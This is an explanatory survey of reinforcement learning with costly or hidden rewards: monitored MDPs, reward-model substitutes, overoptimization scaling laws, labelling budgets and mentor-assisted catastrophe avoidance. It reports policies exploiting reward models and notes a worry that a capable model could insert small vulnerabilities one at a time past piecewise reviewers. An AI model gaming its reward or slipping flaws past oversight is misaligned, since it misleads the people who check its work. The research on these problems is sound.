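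A problem is solvable if the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances. If at least one reward always stays hidden, the problem is unsolvable, and no amount of training can guarantee that the agent finds the best policy, because the hidden reward could be the highest or the lowest.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between three directions. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see the result.

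The agent cannot distinguish a world with a chest on the left from one with a snake there. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value. The agent acts as if there is a snake on the left and goes up to the gold. In a solvable problem nothing stays hidden, so the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy.

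### The Monitored MBIE-EB algorithm

Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm builds on MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2008. MBIE-EB estimates each action's reward and where the action leads, then adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action and $\beta$ scales the bonus. With $\beta=1$, the bonus is 1 after one attempt and 0.1 after 100. The agent follows the policy that looks best with the bonuses included, so it tries unfamiliar actions until it has enough data on them.

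Monitored MBIE-EB changes this in three ways. It first gives separate bonuses for the different things the agent has to learn:

$$\tilde{R}=\bar{R}^{e}+\frac{\beta^{e}}{\sqrt{N^{e}}}+\bar{R}^{m}+\frac{\beta^{m}}{\sqrt{N^{m}}}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\bar{R}^{e}$ and $\bar{R}^{m}$ are the estimated rewards from the environment and the monitor, and the last term covers uncertainty about where actions lead. The count $N^{e}$ increases only when the agent sees the environment's reward. If the robot carries a plate 100 times and sees the reward 25 times, $N^{e}$ is 25. Separate counts also let the agent use what it already knows about the monitor, for example that the owner is always in the kitchen.

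With separate bonuses, the agent in the snake-or-treasure example would keep going left forever. It never observes the reward for going left, so $N^{e}$ stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks. The second change therefore replaces optimism with pessimism. Until the agent has observed a reward at least once, it plans as if that reward were the lowest possible.

Pessimism has the opposite problem, because it can make the agent give up on a reward that is merely hard to observe. If the owner checks on the robot once an hour, the robot might stop carrying plates before she ever sees it carry one. The third change adds a second copy of MBIE-EB, which alternates with the first and directs the agent towards rewards it has not yet seen. The agent assumes the worst about an action's reward only after trying the action often enough in this search without seeing the reward.

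The number of attempts an agent needs before it can be fairly confident that a reward is permanently hidden depends on how rarely the reward can be visible. If the agent would see the reward in 1% of attempts, it needs about 300 attempts in a row without seeing it before the chance of such a run falls below 5%. If it would see the reward in 0.1% of attempts, it needs about 3,000. The agent can therefore never be completely certain that a reward is permanently hidden.

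Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm on more than four dozen simulated benchmarks. It learned faster than Directed Exploration-Exploitation, an earlier algorithm for monitored problems, and faster still when it started with a model of how the monitor worked. It found the best policy in solvable problems and the minimax-optimal policy in unsolvable ones.

They also prove the first limit on how much experience an agent needs in this setting. Earlier proofs showed only that an agent would eventually find the best policy in a solvable problem, and gave no limit on how long that would take. The new limit is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and the required precision. It covers both solvable and unsolvable problems, but only those with a finite number of states and actions. A robot with a camera, for example, has too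 many possible images to count each one separately.

### The cost of assuming the worst

A pessimistic agent ignores evidence about how likely the worst case is. Suppose the gold is worth 1, the chest 5 and the snake −10. Going left is better on average if the chance of a chest is above about 73%. Even if the designer is 99% sure there is a chest, the minimax-optimal agent still goes up, and earns an average of 3.85 less per episode than it would by going left.

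The size of this loss also shows how much making the reward visible would be worth. If a chest and a snake are equally likely, one look to the left has a 50% chance of raising the agent's reward from 1 to 5, for an average gain of 2 per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, installing a camera there or sending someone to check would be worth up to 2,000 units of reward.

Pessimism does more harm when several hidden rewards come in a row. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and the robot has to take ten steps through a corridor with no camera to reach a table where the owner is watching. The robot plans as if the rewards in the corridor total −10, though they may actually total 0. It therefore goes only if it expects the table to yield over 10 more reward than staying where it is.

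A designer can sometimes avoid this by describing the problem differently. If carrying a plate is worth the same at any hour, the time of day should be part of the monitor's state, not the environment's. When the robot works unsupervised in the evening, it can then use the rewards it saw in the afternoon. Otherwise, it treats every evening task as a new one with a reward it has never seen.

The worst-case assumption also does not prevent harm during training. The agent has to try an action many times to find out whether its reward can ever be visible. If there is a snake on the left, the agent may meet it each time before settling for the gold.

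## Cheaper oracles in place of the human

When a reward goes unobserved because nobody has time to check it, developers can replace the human with a cheaper oracle. They mostly use three substitutes.

| Substitute | How it answers | What it costs | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Predicts a score from past answers | Human answers to train it, then a small computation per score | Behaviour unlike its training data |
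| Language model as judge | Reads written instructions and the agent's output, then gives a verdict | A fee or a larger computation per verdict | Questions it cannot judge but answers confidently |
| Checking program | Compares a result with a stored answer, or runs tests | Almost nothing per check, once someone has supplied the answer or the tests | Anything the answer or the tests leave out |

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, find that language models that reason before they judge handle unfamiliar inputs better than reward models do, even without extra training. But their verdicts take so much more computation that they are hard to use for every step of training. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every language model judge tested was confident but did little better than chance on prose with no reference answer.

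A checking program doesn't have to predict what people like, but it checks only a small part of the work. A program that compares only the final answer to a sum will accept a lucky guess, and one that runs ten tests on a piece of software will accept software that passes those tests but fails on an eleventh input.

### How training exploits a reward model

A substitute that is wrong 5% of the time at first can be wrong more often as training continues, because the policy shifts toward behavior that the substitute overrates. Suppose the table robot's reward model learned from clips of slow and moderate movement, in which faster was better. It may predict even higher rewards for speeds that no clip showed. The policy then speeds up until the cups spill, and the reward model still gives it a high score.

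Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used up to 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and measured how the true reward changed.

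They optimised in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the small reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies behave identically and grows as their behaviour separates. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed

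$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=2.5$ with a true reward of 1.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. At $d=5$ the whole gain has gone. The small reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning.

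Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 responses. When they tested it on up to 60,000, it predicted the results well.

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and both vary by the same amount, then responses that score 2 points above the mean are on average only 1 point above it in true reward, and the other point is luck. Such noise can slow the rise in true reward but can't reverse it, so the fall after the peak must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy reaches unfamiliar behaviour.

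More human answers help only above a minimum number. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the true reward, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots learned from only 700 answers, so the minimum depends on the task.

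In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too. Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds of new answers did not end the exploitation either.

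### How much more answers can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

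$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they can at most identify the best of $2M$. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand responses is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9. With $p=1$ and no limit on $K$, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the maximum gain from about 4.6 standard deviations to 5.1. In this model, then, a method that needs a tenth of the answers saves a lot of money, but spending the savings on more answers would improve the policy by only about 10%.

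The formula also suggests that $K$, the limit on how far the policy can move, should grow with $\ln(pM)$, since a smaller $K$ wastes some of the answers and a larger one risks exploitation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ by replacing people with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The data therefore show strongly diminishing returns but are much weaker evidence for the exact formula.

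The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a related way of reweighting responses, but not reinforcement learning. This matters for choosing $K$ because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same true reward. The theory also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, so it doesn't describe an agent that chooses its questions as it learns.

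### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy a few answers from an expert, many from a cheaper source, or some of each. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this choice using yes-or-no questions about language, such as whether a sentence sensibly continues a story.

Their cheap labeller was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the dataset's correct answers served as the good labels. They set the price of a good label at \$1 and a cheap one at 10 cents. A model with 8 billion parameters trained first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. The table gives the best accuracy they reached at each budget, averaged over three tasks. The last column is calculated from the rounded shares, assuming the whole budget went on labels.

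| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Money spent on cheap labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% | About 47% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% | About 4% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

A developer with a small budget cannot afford enough good labels to teach the model anything, but even mediocre labels improve it. With a large budget, good labels alone are enough. Mallen and Belrose call the range between these the mixed regime, where buying both kinds works best. The model first learns the task from the cheap labels. After that, more cheap labels add little, and the good labels correct the cheap ones' errors. At \$257, the best plan split the money almost equally between about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones.

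The boundaries between regimes depend on the model and on how accurate the cheap labels are. When cheap labels are more accurate, the mixed regime is less pronounced because they work well on their own. Larger models need fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 good labels did not reliably draw out the knowledge stored in the 8-billion-parameter model, but they drew out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the fewest that the company's training service accepts.

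Two changes cost almost nothing. Putting two example questions with cheap labels into each prompt raised accuracy at \$65 from 70% to 75%. Using the model's uncertainty after the cheap stage to choose which questions got good labels gave 79% instead of 77% at \$257, a difference within the margin of error.

The prices are invented, and they exclude the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the cheap labeller. At \$1 each, those labels would cost more than the largest budget in the table. Leaving this cost out is reasonable if the small model only stands in for a hurried or inexpert person, but a developer who had to build such a model would need to include it.

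It is also unclear whether the result carries over from classification to preferences. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described experiments at OpenAI in which large models were trained on labels from small ones. The large models clearly outperformed the small ones on language tasks, but hardly did so when predicting which response people prefer. If a reward model trained on cheap labels performs little better than the cheap labeller, the mixed regime could shrink or disappear. Leike notes that people make different mistakes from small models, so this is an argument by analogy.

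The good labels can take a different form from the cheap ones. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide a budget between correct answers and comparisons of AI-generated answers, and learn the best division from the data. They prove that their estimates become as precise as possible with enough data, but they estimate properties of a dataset and do not train an agent.

### Sending only the hard questions to people

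A developer can also decide question by question. Suppose a cheap judge reports a probability $p$ that its verdict is right, a wrong label does damage worth $L$, and a reliable answer costs $c$. Paying for the reliable answer is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)L>c$$

If a wrong label costs \$100 and a lawyer's comparison costs \$32, the developer should keep the automated judge's verdict whenever $p$, the judge's confidence in that verdict, is above 68%. The saving depends on how often the judge is that confident, and the losses from wrong labels depend on how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

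*JEV-as-a-Judge* shows how the rule of passing uncertain cases to a more expensive language model can fail. JEV is a commercial judge of middling accuracy that returns a verdict and a probability for each option, with no explanation. People reviewed 69 cases from one benchmark in which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 in 57 and with JEV in one, so passing such cases on helps. But on prose without a reference answer, JEV's confident verdicts were little better than chance. The rule would accept them, and the stronger judge would have done no better.

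*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) uses confidence scores to try to guarantee that accepted verdicts agree with people at least 85% of the time. Three language models of increasing size judge in turn, and each passes on the cases it is unsure about. With confidence scores learned for this purpose, the system met the target in 94.8% of runs on one dataset but only 51.6% on another, a collection of comparisons about helpful and harmless responses. Relying on GPT-4's own confidence met the target in no runs on either dataset.

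An unsure judge can also look for more evidence before anyone pays for human review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web and tries again, and sends a case to a human reviewer only if it is still unsure. This works better for questions of fact, which a search can settle, than for questions of taste.

Several systems choose between a model and a person. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both a human and a language model. They trained a program to predict how good a reward model would be after training on any given mixture of the two kinds of label, then picked the mixture with the best prediction. The resulting reward model was better than one trained on either kind alone. They found the same on three other datasets, although these tests simulated the choice using existing labels.

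Human labels are not always better than a model's, since people's answers vary more. People helped most with prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complicated aims. A developer who sends every question to a person may therefore pay more for a worse reward model.

*RLTHF* (2025) first has a language model label every example. It trains a reward model on those labels, uses the reward model's scores to find examples that were probably mislabelled, and has people correct them. The paper claims that this matches the quality of full human labelling with less than half of the human work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people also verify some of the labels, which then guide the language models that label the rest.

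Sending only the reward model's uncertain cases to a stronger judge reduces the number of calls. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the judge during reinforcement learning. For the same number of calls, sending it uncertain cases gave better results than sending it random ones. They suggest that people could judge the most uncertain cases in the same way, which would also give the reward model examples of the policy's latest behaviour.

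All these savings depend on people giving their own answers. A paid labeller who has an AI assistant may accept its suggestion, so the developer pays human rates for an answer from a model. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting tasks on which the assistant is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus to workers who notice.

The checks use up part of the budget. Suppose an answer costs \$1, one task in ten is planted, and each planted task costs another \$1 to prepare and \$2 in bonus. Then \$1,000 buys about 770 answers, of which about 690 are new labels, 31% fewer than without the checks. That loss is worthwhile if the workers would otherwise have copied the assistant, but not if they were already careful.

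### Buying correct answers during training

Programs that check answers avoid many of these difficulties when a task has a definite answer, but someone has to supply that answer. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a language model that trains on mathematics questions but can get the correct answers to only some of them.

For the rest, the model labels its own work. It writes several solutions to a question, and the training software treats the most common final answer as correct. This adds no labeling cost and works well at first, because a model that often reaches the same answer is often right. But when the most common answer is wrong, training rewards it, which makes that answer more common next time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, performance rose, then collapsed as the labels became less accurate. When the researchers removed the wrong labels,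 training stayed stable.

They therefore ask which wrong labels do the most damage. The training algorithm scores each solution relative to the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage. Positive advantages make a solution more likely and negative ones make it less likely. The damage from a free label is the distance between the advantages it produces, $\tilde{A}$, and those the correct answer would produce, $A$:

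$$\text{CAG}=\lVert A-\tilde{A}\rVert_2$$

CAG stands for corrective advantage gap. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and five of them agree on an answer.

| The correct answer appears in | CAG |
|---|---|
| The five solutions that agree | 0 |
| None of the eight | 2.8 |
| One of the other three, with the remaining two wrong | 4.9 |
| All of the other three | 5.7 |

Buying the correct answer helps most when the model has found the right solution but the majority vote picks a wrong one. In the last row, the free label rewards the wrong solutions over the right one, and the correct label reverses this. When none of the solutions is right, the correct answer gives them all the same reward, which prevents harm but gives training no correct solution to reinforce.

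Nobody can calculate the CAG before buying the answer, so Wang and colleagues predict it. Their method, CARE, goes through these steps for every batch of questions:

1. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority answer is to be correct. It uses the spread of answers, the lengths of the solutions and the model's internal activity.
2. The software keeps the free labels it rates most reliable, and gives each one a weight equal to its estimated probability of being correct.
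3. For the remaining questions, another classifier predicts how many of the outvoted solutions are right, which gives an expected CAG.
4. The software buys answers to the questions with the highest expected CAG, up to the budget, and drops the other questions from the batch.
5. The policy trains on the bought and free labels, and the bought ones also improve the classifiers.

Wang and colleagues tested CARE on three sizes of the Qwen3 language model with a budget of 20% of the answers. The scores are average percentages over six mathematics tests.

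| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Free labels only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% bought at random, the rest free | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% bought by true CAG, the rest free | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% bought | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| 100% bought | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Buying a random fifth of the answers was almost useless. CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between free labels and a full set of correct labels. On the smallest model, it matched the full set with 40% of the answers.

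Good selection explains only part of CARE's advantage. The method in the fourth row uses the true CAG, which CARE can only estimate, but it did worse than CARE on every model. On the smallest model, it did no better than free labels alone. The difference is that CARE discards questions whose free labels look unreliable, while the other methods keep training on them. The competing methods improved when Wang and colleagues removed their free labels altogether. A developer with a small budget may therefore gain as much from ignoring doubtful free labels as from choosing carefully which ones to replace.

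The experiment used answers already in the dataset, so it did not test delays or mistakes by whoever supplies them. The method also relies on majority voting, which requires answers that a program can match exactly, so it is poorly suited to tasks like essay writing, where two responses rarely agree word for word.

### Stand-ins for rewards that take minutes to compute

An automated oracle can be accurate but too slow. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni et al., 2022) trained an agent to reduce the drag on an aircraft wing by adjusting how air blows out of or into small sections of its surface. Each reward came from an airflow simulation that took two to three minutes. Training used about 9 million rewards, so computing them one at a time would have taken roughly 40 years.

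One approach replaced the simulation with a neural network and corrected the network during training. The network first learns from a set of states with known rewards, and the agent then trains on its predictions. Periodically, the software picks a few of the states the agent has visited, runs the real simulation on them and retrains the network on the results. In the chemistry tasks, the software picked the molecules on which an ensemble of three networks disagreed most.

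| Task | Real evaluations | Predicted rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules with a desired property | 4,000 | 200,000 | 50 |
| Improving the electronic properties of a molecule | 4,000 | 25,000 | 6.25 |
| Reducing drag on a wing | 3,000 | 9,000,000 | 3,000 |

Eberhard and colleagues call these ratios speed-ups, but the ratios compare numbers of evaluations, not measured hours. They exclude the time spent training the networks and, for the molecules, the starting dataset of about 134,000 molecules with known properties.

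Whether the network needed correcting depended on how far the agent moved from the starting data. In the first task, the agent could make 40 changes to a molecule and soon built molecules much larger than any in that data. When the network was never updated, the agent learned to find molecules that the network wrongly rated as good drug candidates, just as Gao and colleagues' policies exploited their reward models. In the second task, the agent could make only five changes, so it stayed close to the starting data, and the uncorrected network did as well as a corrected one. In the wing task, the agent barely improved on its starting point without corrections, but drag fell sharply each time the network was retrained.

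For the designed molecules, the real reward took little enough computation to train a comparison agent on it directly, and training on the corrected network worked about as well. No such comparison was possible for the other two tasks, where the evidence is that the network's predictions matched real evaluations of sampled molecules and that real simulations confirmed the lower drag.

### Judging long outputs in pieces

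None of these substitutes helps much if every good label requires someone to read for hours. An older idea is to have people judge smaller pieces of the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy sets goals and a low-level policy carries them out. For the table robot, the high-level policy might choose "clear the glasses, then the plates", and the low-level policy would move the arm. A person could then judge the plan and a short clip of each part instead of watching the whole evening.

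Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this arrangement mathematically, assuming that a person can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size. If the person gives numerical scores, the paper's algorithm can learn the whole task from feedback on the low-level parts, with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the person only compares outputs, the agent needs feedback at both the high and low levels.

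Comparisons alone might not be enough for a robot to decide how to clear a table. Comparing ways to clear the glasses shows which is best, but not whether to clear the glasses before the plates. Scores on a common scale would settle that, because the robot could add them up.

The approach depends on reviewers being able to tell from the parts whether the whole is good. Ten changes to a program may each look harmless to their reviewers but together open a security hole. Leike raises a similar worry that a capable model could add small vulnerabilities one at a time and exploit them later. Reviewers who each see only one piece would miss this, however carefully they judge it.

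Another way to shorten a review is to have a model help with it. Leike describes a model trained to point out bugs in code. It missed far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than an ordinary chatbot did. When people used it to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them, they did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Training the agent to write solutions that are easier to check gave a clearer result. In the experiment Leike describes, one model tried to solve school mathematics problems correctly and another tried to write convincing wrong solutions, while a small model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at spotting mistakes. Their accuracy fell when the training was only for correct answers. But the easily checked model solved fewer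 problems than it could have, so the developer gave up some of the agent's ability in exchange for shorter reviews.

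## Asking less when mistakes cannot be undone

The methods so far accept some mistakes in exchange for asking less, because the agent can recover the lost reward later. But if the table robot swings its arm into a guest's face, years of clearing tables well will not undo the injury. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call any such irreparable harm a catastrophe and study whether an agent can avoid one while asking for help less and less often.

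An agent can't rely on trial and error when a mistake can't be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. An agent that doesn't know which action is which can find out only by risking the trap, so no algorithm does well in both possible worlds. To avoid the trap reliably, the agent needs either prior knowledge or someone to ask.

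### Average risk and total risk

When mistakes are recoverable, regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps is a good result, because the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The same standard is useless for catastrophes. Suppose each of $T$ steps carries a risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The average risk vanishes as $T$ grows, but the chance of surviving every step is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)^{T}\approx e^{-\sqrt{T}}$$

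With 100 steps, the risk per step is 10% and the agent survives about three times in 100,000. With 10,000 steps, the risk per step is only 1%, but the chance of survival is about $10^{-44}$.

Reducing the risk per step to $1/T$ still leaves only a 37% chance of surviving all $T$ steps. The risk per step has to shrink faster than $1/T$ for the total risk to approach zero as $T$ grows. At $1/T^{1.5}$, for example, each of 10,000 steps carries a risk of one in a million, and the total is about 1%. An agent with a longer task therefore has to be more careful from the first step.

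### Acting or asking a mentor

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the oracle is a mentor. At each step, the agent observes its situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ would take, and that action counts as its own for that step.

Every action has a payoff $\mu_t$, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole task. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

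$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

If the mentor would get through the task 99% of the time and the agent 96%, the regret is 0.03.

The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. If the robot carries a knife past a guest and nothing happens, it cannot tell whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

As $T$ grows, a good algorithm's total regret must approach zero, and so must the share of steps on which it queries the oracle.

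### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet both goals in every problem. For any algorithm that asks on a share of steps that falls to zero, they construct problems in which its regret approaches 1, which means the mentor always avoids catastrophe and the agent almost never does. In general, then, an agent must keep asking on a substantial share of steps or accept near-certain failure.

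The construction works like this:

1. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range from 0 to 1 consists of many equal sections.
2. In every section, a coin toss decides which action is safe.
3. The other action carries a small risk, which is zero at the edges of the section and highest in the middle. Since the risk always returns to zero at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without a sudden jump. An answer about one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.
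4. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them, and half of its guesses are wrong.

The number of sections must be larger than the number of questions, or the agent could ask once in each section. It must also be smaller than the number of steps, because with too many sections the risk can barely rise before the next edge. With one section per step and risk rising at a slope of 1, even an agent that was always wrong would survive about 78% of the time.

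If an agent can ask 1,000 questions in a million steps and there are about 31,600 sections, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0008%. But the agent takes a wrong action on nearly half a million steps, so its chance of survival is about 2%. With 10,000 questions in 100 million steps and a million sections, that chance falls to about four in a million.

These problems become more complex as the task gets longer. In a world with a fixed number of sections, the agent could eventually ask about every one and then stop. The positive result depends on the assumption that new detail does not keep appearing forever.

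### Conditions for asking less

One condition is local generalisation, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\leq L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between them and $L$ is a constant. If $L$ is 0.5 and two situations are 0.02 apart, using the answer from one in the other changes the risk by at most one percentage point.

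Whether the condition holds depends on how the agent describes its situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a suitable description would have to place the two spots far apart.

Local generalisation is not enough by itself, because the problems in the impossibility proof satisfy it. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Two standard measures of simplicity apply when there are two actions:

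- The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The class of rules that call a speed safe below some threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes a fast speed safe and a slower one unsafe.
- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner may have to make before it identifies the right policy, when an adversary picks the situations one at a time.

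The result holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are "smooth", meaning that they are chosen with enough randomness that they can't all fall in a tiny range. The threshold rules need smoothness because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. It is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing speeds closer and closer to the threshold.

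### An algorithm that asks less over time

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues combines random questions with questions about unfamiliar situations:

1. It starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weights.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
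3. If it hasn't asked, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights and looks at the action that this candidate proposes.
4. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Step 4 compares only situations with the same action because the mentor's choice of one action is no evidence that a different action is safe. To push a glass across the table, the robot needs a similar case in which the mentor pushed something, and a nearly identical case in which the mentor lifted the glass does not count.

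The random questions make wrong actions rare, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. Suppose the agent takes a million steps, each situation is described by a single number between 0 and 1, and $L$ is 1. The algorithm then asks at random on 10% of steps and treats anything more than 0.0001 away as unfamiliar. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, it takes about 100 actions that the mentor would not have taken. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so together they add at most about 1%.

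If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Both approach zero, so under these conditions the agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while depending on the mentor less.

### Earning reward as well

If standing still were safe, an agent could avoid catastrophe just by doing that. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn reward when its actions permanently change what happens next. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues answered this question for agents that cannot start over and may never see the same state twice.

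Their definition of regret compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's, with each starting from the same place and facing the consequences of its own actions. Some earlier definitions judge the agent only on the states it reaches, so an agent that falls into a trap has no further regret, because all its actions there are equally bad.

The proof turns a guarantee about safety into one about reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a wrong turn can cost at most 1 for every step that remains. The total regret is therefore at most

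$$(T+1)\times\text{total extra risk}$$

where the total extra risk is the algorithm's limit on added catastrophe risk, summed over all steps. Because that limit shrinks as $T$ grows, the average reward lost per step shrinks too. The proof requires a guarantee that holds for every problem of this kind. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment would not ensure high reward there.

With this method, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, slower than $T$. The agent doesn't need to see its rewards, but it isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor.

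### Bayesian methods

Earlier methods achieved much the same goals without a similarity measure. Their agents keep a list of hypotheses about the world or the mentor and update the probability of each as evidence comes in.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that collects its most probable world-models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its beliefs, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. The agent does not assume the worst about every reward it never sees, because it ignores the least probable models.

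To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and estimates the reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor act for that step if the estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero.

For any event that has never happened, such as the robot starting a fire, the agent's list includes a world that matches the real one until the first fire and gives no reward afterwards. As long as the agent takes that world seriously, causing a fire looks worthless. If $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gives this world, the chance that it ever causes the first fire on its own is at most

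$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

The designers do not have to list fires as a danger, but they may need to make the agent extremely pessimistic. If $w_E$ is 0.00001, limiting the chance of a fire to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. The same pessimism also discourages the agent from causing harmless new events.

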